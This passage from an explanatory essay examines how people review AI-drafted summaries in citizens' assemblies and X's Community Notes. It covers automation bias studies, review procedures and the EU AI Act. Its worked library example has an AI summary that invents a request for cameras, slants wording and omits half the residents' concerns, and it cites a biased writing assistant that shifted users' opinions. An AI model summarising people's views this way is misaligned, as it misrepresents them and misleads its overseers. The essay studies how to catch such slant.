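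AI accounts have also been writing Community Notes since September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this arrangement, with people doing all the rating. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the first seven months, and 18.0% of those notes earned enough support to appear publicly, more than double the rate for notes written by people.

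*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, found that the AI writer it tested had a lower success rate than people, at 13.07% compared with 18.02%. But the AI writer submitted its notes later, when they attracted fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

Volunteers leave more than four fifths of AI notes unpublished, mostly because they don't get round to rating them. The Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three quarters of the notes written since September, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. A low approval rate is therefore poor evidence of careful review, as it was for facilitators.

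X's researchers treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in published notes. It also describes models that save raters' time by directing them to the notes most likely to succeed. This is sensible, but it lets a model influence which drafts people review, much as the Habermas Machine's predicted votes determine which statements a group sees.

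Fewer people may be rating the notes. Researchers cited by the news site Indicator found that the numbers of contributors and ratings both fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok, although this doesn't prove that Grok caused the decline. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to DiResta, the six AI writers that now dominate the programme belong to X itself.

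DiResta, who wrote *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), joined the programme as a rater in 2022 and has since built an AI writer for it. Volunteers still do the voting, but one company now supplies much of the material they vote on.

X has also invited volunteers to improve AI drafts instead of only rating them. An AI writes the first version and volunteers suggest changes, but X's system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people.

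The suggestions didn't necessarily make the notes worse. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, while the median was 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. About three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note, so few people may have cared about those posts. Still, the result shows that the chance to improve a draft may not attract enough people.

Assembly members should check more carefully than raters on X, because they are checking an account of their own views and have already committed several days to the process. Raters on X are judging a claim about a stranger's post and can stop whenever they like.

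### Tired reviewers and polite ones

Even committed members get tired. On the day of the final vote in Esch, members went through the administration's comments, revised their recommendations and voted on all 73 measures. The report records 28 votes on each of the first 17 measures it lists, but 25 on most of the last 17. If members voted in roughly that order, a few had left or stopped voting by the end. Anton and Thielen list time pressure in the final phase among the assembly's difficulties.

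A member with a serious objection had to stand up, and the assembly would withdraw a measure only if more than eight people stood. No measure drew more than one such objection. A secret ballot might have produced more, because standing up alone in front of a room takes some nerve. But members may simply have agreed after months of work, and many did register minor concerns, including 11 of the 26 who voted on setting up neighbourhood centres.

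Correcting an analysis at the table is similarly awkward. Someone whose point was left out of the text has to say so to the facilitator and their neighbours, which can sound self-important. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments avoided this by writing their critiques privately.

Language barriers can make checking even harder. Esch's organisers began with mixed-language tables but switched to grouping people by language after some members hesitated to speak. One Turkish-speaking member worked in French-speaking groups with her husband interpreting. She could have asked for a translated analysis, but to correct it she would still have had to raise any error with the table through her husband.

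### Whose text it is

A statement has more authority if the people it represents have approved it, because a facilitator can't agree on their behalf. But participants can approve a text without feeling it is theirs. Facilitators told Chwalisz and colleagues of an "instant lacklustreness" when AI takes over making sense of a discussion, as people notice that their job has gone. Zakia Elvang of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy worries about a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the encounter.

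Shutaro Aoyama, one of the developers of Cartographer, has raised much the same concern. The tool, used in Japanese assemblies, asks members to work out their own views before they talk to one another. Aoyama calls the way such a tool can fail "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that the software writes something coherent for people and hands it back as if they had said it. A participant in the study by Laouris and colleagues made a similar but smaller point, that a standard AI detector easily recognised the rewritten texts.

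If the facilitators are right, loss of ownership is also a problem for review, since people have less reason to correct a text they don't care about. Their complaint deserves some caution because software could take over part of the facilitators' work, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. DemocracyNext reports the opposite from Esch, saying the software helped members see their contributions "reflected back in their own words". The two accounts may be compatible, because the Esch members' own worksheets, cards and presentations remained the main source for the recommendations, so the software didn't take all of the work away from them.

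The Swiss members, who used no AI, rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11. There was no matching assembly that corrected AI drafts, so it is unclear how much of their satisfaction came from writing the text themselves. Organisers could compare the two approaches by having some groups write their own first drafts and others correct an AI's, then asking members a month later to explain a recommendation without looking at it.

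## Review procedures that make slant easier to catch

Organisers can try to make slant easier to catch by changing what reviewers do before they see the draft, what they compare it with, or who has to agree before the group uses it. Asking reviewers to be careful does little to show them what a draft leaves out. Hardly anyone has tested these procedures on group statements, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one person judged an AI's answer.

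### Ten comments and a flawed summary

Suppose a town library plans to stay open until 10 p.m., with no staff after 6 p.m. and residents letting themselves in with a card. Ten residents comment:

1. I could study there after work.
2. I work shifts, so late opening would suit me.
3. Fine, as long as it doesn't cost more.
4. Open late, but keep one librarian on duty.
5. I wouldn't feel safe there at night without staff.
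6. My daughter is 14, and I wouldn't let her go if nobody was in charge.
7. The librarian helps me fill in benefit forms. A machine can't.
8. Is this really a way to cut jobs?
9. Try it for three months first.
10. Mend the roof in the children's room before spending money on this.

A language model drafts this summary: "Residents welcomed plans to modernise the library with longer opening hours. Some felt nervous about safety and asked for cameras. Most would support a trial."

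Nobody asked for cameras, and only one resident proposed a trial. "Modernise" makes the plan sound like progress, while "nervous" presents an objection to the lack of staff as a feeling. The summary's worst fault is that it never mentions staff, although half the comments are about them. It also omits the condition about cost and the leaking roof. Nobody thought of opening late with staff on two evenings a week, which might have suited most of these people.

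### Writing down the main points first

Before anyone opens the draft, the facilitator and a few members could each spend three minutes writing down the main points of the discussion, so that a fluent draft doesn't shape what they remember. In the library case, most of them would probably list staffing and then notice that the summary left it out. The roof came up only once, so their notes might omit it too.

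The best-known experiment on this idea is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some versions of the task showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Others made people decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

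When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice straight away, 27% with a forcing function (such as deciding first or waiting briefly), and 49% with no AI. Forcing functions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong advice.

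A later test is less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge from witness statements how likely a defendant was to be guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its advice got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. But when the people who had judged first saw the advice and could change their verdict, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% for people who had started with the advice. A second experiment with 260 people showed the same pattern.

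Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong advice outright, but another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which the statements didn't support either. A facilitator could likewise settle on a position between their own notes and a slanted summary. Notes are therefore more useful if the reviewer can't alter them afterwards and someone else compares them with the draft.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Medical teachers have also trained people to use forcing strategies. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study where this reduced errors and another where it didn't.

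Six eye doctors interviewed for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) pointed out that forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output uses up the time the AI had saved. People may also defend a mistaken first impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record their own estimate before seeing an AI's, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong starting point.

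The procedure can also give the facilitator more power. If the draft has to match the facilitator's notes, the facilitator has in effect written the outline. Having several people write notes helps, as does using the notes only as a reason to go back to the comments.

### Checking the draft against every comment

Omissions are easier to find if reviewers go through the comments one at a time and mark the summary sentence that covers each. For the library, the five comments about cost, a librarian on duty, benefit forms, jobs and the roof would have no match. Reviewers can then trace each claim in the summary back to the comments behind it. This would show that nobody asked for cameras and that "most" is based on one person's comment.

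The check is less likely to catch slanted wording. The comment from the resident who wants to study after work has a matching sentence, so a reviewer could miss the word "modernise". A hurried reviewer might also mark the parent's comment as covered because the summary mentions safety, although the parent's point was that nobody would be in charge. The check also can't turn up the idea of two staffed evenings, because no comment mentions it.

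Some indirect evidence supports such a list. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on an AI's wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Putting the comments beside the draft makes checking it easier than writing a new summary. Without something specific to check, people may look at whatever comes to mind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent doing programming tasks. They made generic checks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

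The time needed grows with the number of comments. At 20 seconds each, ten comments take about three minutes and 1,000 take more than five and a half hours. Members could share the work, or a model could propose the matches, but models have also been poor at catching omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. Seven errors went undetected in every review, and all seven were deletions. These systems saw only the altered papers, but Litvak also cites a 2025 benchmark on which models did badly at finding deleted passages even when they had the original.

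Newer models may do better, but people should still read the matches a model proposes, because a false match could hide an omission that would otherwise have shown up as a blank.

The person who keeps the list decides whether "safety" covers the parent's comment and whether a single remark about a roof belongs in the summary. If a short reason is written beside each omitted comment, members can at least dispute those reasons.

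### Prompts and displays that didn't help

Organisers may hope that software can guide reviewers through a draft. Three experiments suggest that this kind of help often makes little difference.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them test its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. In the first of two waves, those with the list did significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

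In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three with planted errors. People who answered questions about the assumptions behind a plan accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. But neither group did clearly better than people who answered no questions, and asking both kinds didn't help. In one adjusted analysis, people who answered the assumption questions gave less accurate feedback than people who answered none. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

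In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned display that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate, so the redesign may have done some harm. A tidy list of ticked comments could likewise make a facilitator more confident without making them more accurate.

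GPT-4 wrote the checking questions in Recchia and colleagues' study, and a closely related model wrote the assumption questions in Ghosh and colleagues' study. A facilitator who asks the drafting model what to check in its summary takes a similar risk, because a model that missed the benefit forms may also leave them out of the checks it suggests.

### Comparing several drafts

A reviewer who compares several drafts is more likely to spot a gap if the organiser uses different instructions for each draft. For the library, one draft could summarise the comments, another could set out the strongest objections and a third could list the conditions people attached to their support. The objections draft would probably include the question about jobs. None of the drafts is likely to include staffed opening on two evenings, which is also missing from the list of comments.

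Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues offers some support. They had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading both sides did not significantly improve final accuracy overall, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time. But people who had read both sides were more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right.

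The result is promising because review exists for those cases. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, and each person faced only one question that the AI had got wrong. The questions also had correct answers, whereas two summaries of the library comments could differ and both be fair.

It's better to show members all three drafts, although they take about three times as long to read as one. If a facilitator picks a favourite in private, the facilitator controls which draft the group sees.

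### Two reviewers with opposed views

The 2023 writing experiment suggests why opposed reviewers might help, since 10% of those who agreed with the biased assistant noticed its slant, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. If two reviewers had these detection rates and judged independently, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%

Two reviewers who shared the slant would have only a 19% chance of catching it. The figures come from people who weren't looking for slant, so only the comparison matters here.

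In the library example, a supporter and an opponent of the plan would read the summary separately, mark what they would change, and then have to agree on a text. Reading separately matters because the pairs in the flight simulator made no fewer errors than people working alone. The opponent would probably object to "modernise" and ask what had happened to the question about jobs. The roof isn't part of either side's case, so both might overlook it.

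Litvak's results also support using reviewers who differ from one another. The best AI reviewer found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. Running the same model again found no more errors. Human reviewers may not behave this way, but a second person is unlikely to add much if they overlook the same things as the first.

Requiring both reviewers to approve gives each a veto, the power that did the most damage in the earlier example about car restrictions. A reviewer who wants the library plan to fail could refuse every summary. Even honest reviewers would cause more delay. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound drafts, independently of the other, together they hold up 19%. Organisers can avoid a deadlock by showing the group both versions when the reviewers can't agree.

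### Reserving time for editing

Reviewers in a hurry are more likely to go along with the draft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice influenced pathologists' estimates more under time pressure. In Finland, members who could rewrite the condensed facts still ran short of time. When planning the assembly, organisers can schedule an editing session and hold no vote on the text until that session is over.

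More time doesn't guarantee a better check, however. After about 20 minutes of research, the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even though they were offered bonuses for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what people already believe. Another possible explanation is that online sources also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

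In a 20-minute session on the library summary, reviewers would do well to split the time evenly between matching comments to the text and rewriting it. Otherwise, they could easily spend the whole session improving the sentences about safety and trials. The session takes time away from discussion, and if only the facilitator attends, it mainly gives one person more time to reshape the text.

### Planting slanted drafts

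Organisers can test how much slant their reviewers miss, which none of these procedures measures. They can mix drafts with known faults among sound ones and count how many of each the reviewers reject. Nuclear power plants similarly test reactor operators on simulated emergencies.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how to score such a test. Someone who rejects everything would catch every planted draft, so the score has to count false alarms as well. They use a standard measure called *d′* (d-prime), which in this setting is

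*d′* = *z*(share of slanted drafts stopped) − *z*(share of sound drafts stopped)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A score of 0 means the reviewer can't tell slanted drafts from sound ones. The three reviewers in the earlier example who each approved 820 of 1,000 drafts would score 1.28, 0 and −0.44.

A reliable score requires many drafts. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25, enough to distinguish a score of 1.28 from zero. A single assembly doesn't have time to review that many. If it planted ten slanted drafts and reviewers caught five, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The test is therefore more practical for a network of organisers, who could use records from past assemblies to train facilitators. Using past records also avoids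 deceiving members or letting a planted draft end up in a real report.

The planted faults have to be realistic. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the AI reviewers to catch, and he made them harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In the library example, an organiser could write a fair summary and then remove the sentence about benefit forms. Gan and Gan point out that a test like this measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error someone has planted, so reviewers who catch invented claims about cameras may still miss an error involving the roof.

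Reviewers may also reject more drafts if they know that some were slanted to test them, and they will learn to look for whatever the test's designer considers slanted. People from different sides should therefore agree on which drafts count as slanted before the test begins.

### Changes that the record supports

Most of these procedures give reviewers more reasons to change a draft, and so more influence over it. Organisers can limit that influence by making reviewers cite a comment, or the lack of one, for every change. A facilitator could delete the mention of cameras because no comment raises them, and add a mention of the benefit forms by citing comment 7. They could also replace "modernise" with a description from the plan, such as opening until 10 p.m. without staff after 6 p.m.

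Under this rule, the facilitator couldn't add the idea of two staffed evenings to a summary of what residents said. The facilitator could still raise it with the group as their own suggestion, which is more honest.

No experiment discussed here tests the rule, though the notes that the French legal committee attached to its drafts are a partial precedent. One of the eye doctors' complaints about judging first was the extra effort of writing down their reasons. The record may also be incomplete, as in Esch, where members could pause the recording. A member whose remark is missing would need another way to get it into the text.

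The rule also does not prevent selective editing. A facilitator who dislikes the library plan could restore every objection and none of the support, with a valid citation for each change. To notice this, someone has to review the changes as a set.

### Letting the group reopen a text

Agudo and colleagues conclude that when a person and an AI disagree, a third party or a committee should decide. In an assembly, the obvious committee is the group itself. Organisers would give members the AI draft and the reviewed text with the changes marked, and let them send any passage back before the final vote.

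The resident who needs help with benefit forms might then notice an omission that everyone else missed. Members could also undo a facilitator's change, which makes this the strongest check on the reviewer's power, but only if they see the original draft.

If reopening a passage takes three members, the resident with the forms may never get a hearing, but if it takes only one, a persistent member could hold up the whole report. One compromise is to let any member reopen a passage once and require more support after that. Late changes also need their own check, as the Finnish groups found when they were unhappy with one another's final wording.

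### What the EU AI Act requires

As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

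Awareness may not be enough, since warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover most deliberation tools, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under democratic processes, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes only systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A citizens' assembly voting on its own recommendations is neither an election nor a referendum. A tool that writes a statement for voters before a referendum would come closer to being covered.

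Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that don't pose a significant risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the exemption as covering systems used for preparatory tasks that a person then follows up. A company might therefore cite human review as a reason why the Act's requirements for effective human oversight don't apply to its product. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, companies that rely on the exemption must still register their systems in a public database, though with less information than before.

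The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025), so it would apply to any deliberation tool that counted as high-risk under that list.

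Organisers could write similar duties into their contract with a software company without waiting for the law. They could also ask for features the Act doesn't mention, such as a screen that shows the original comments beside the draft.
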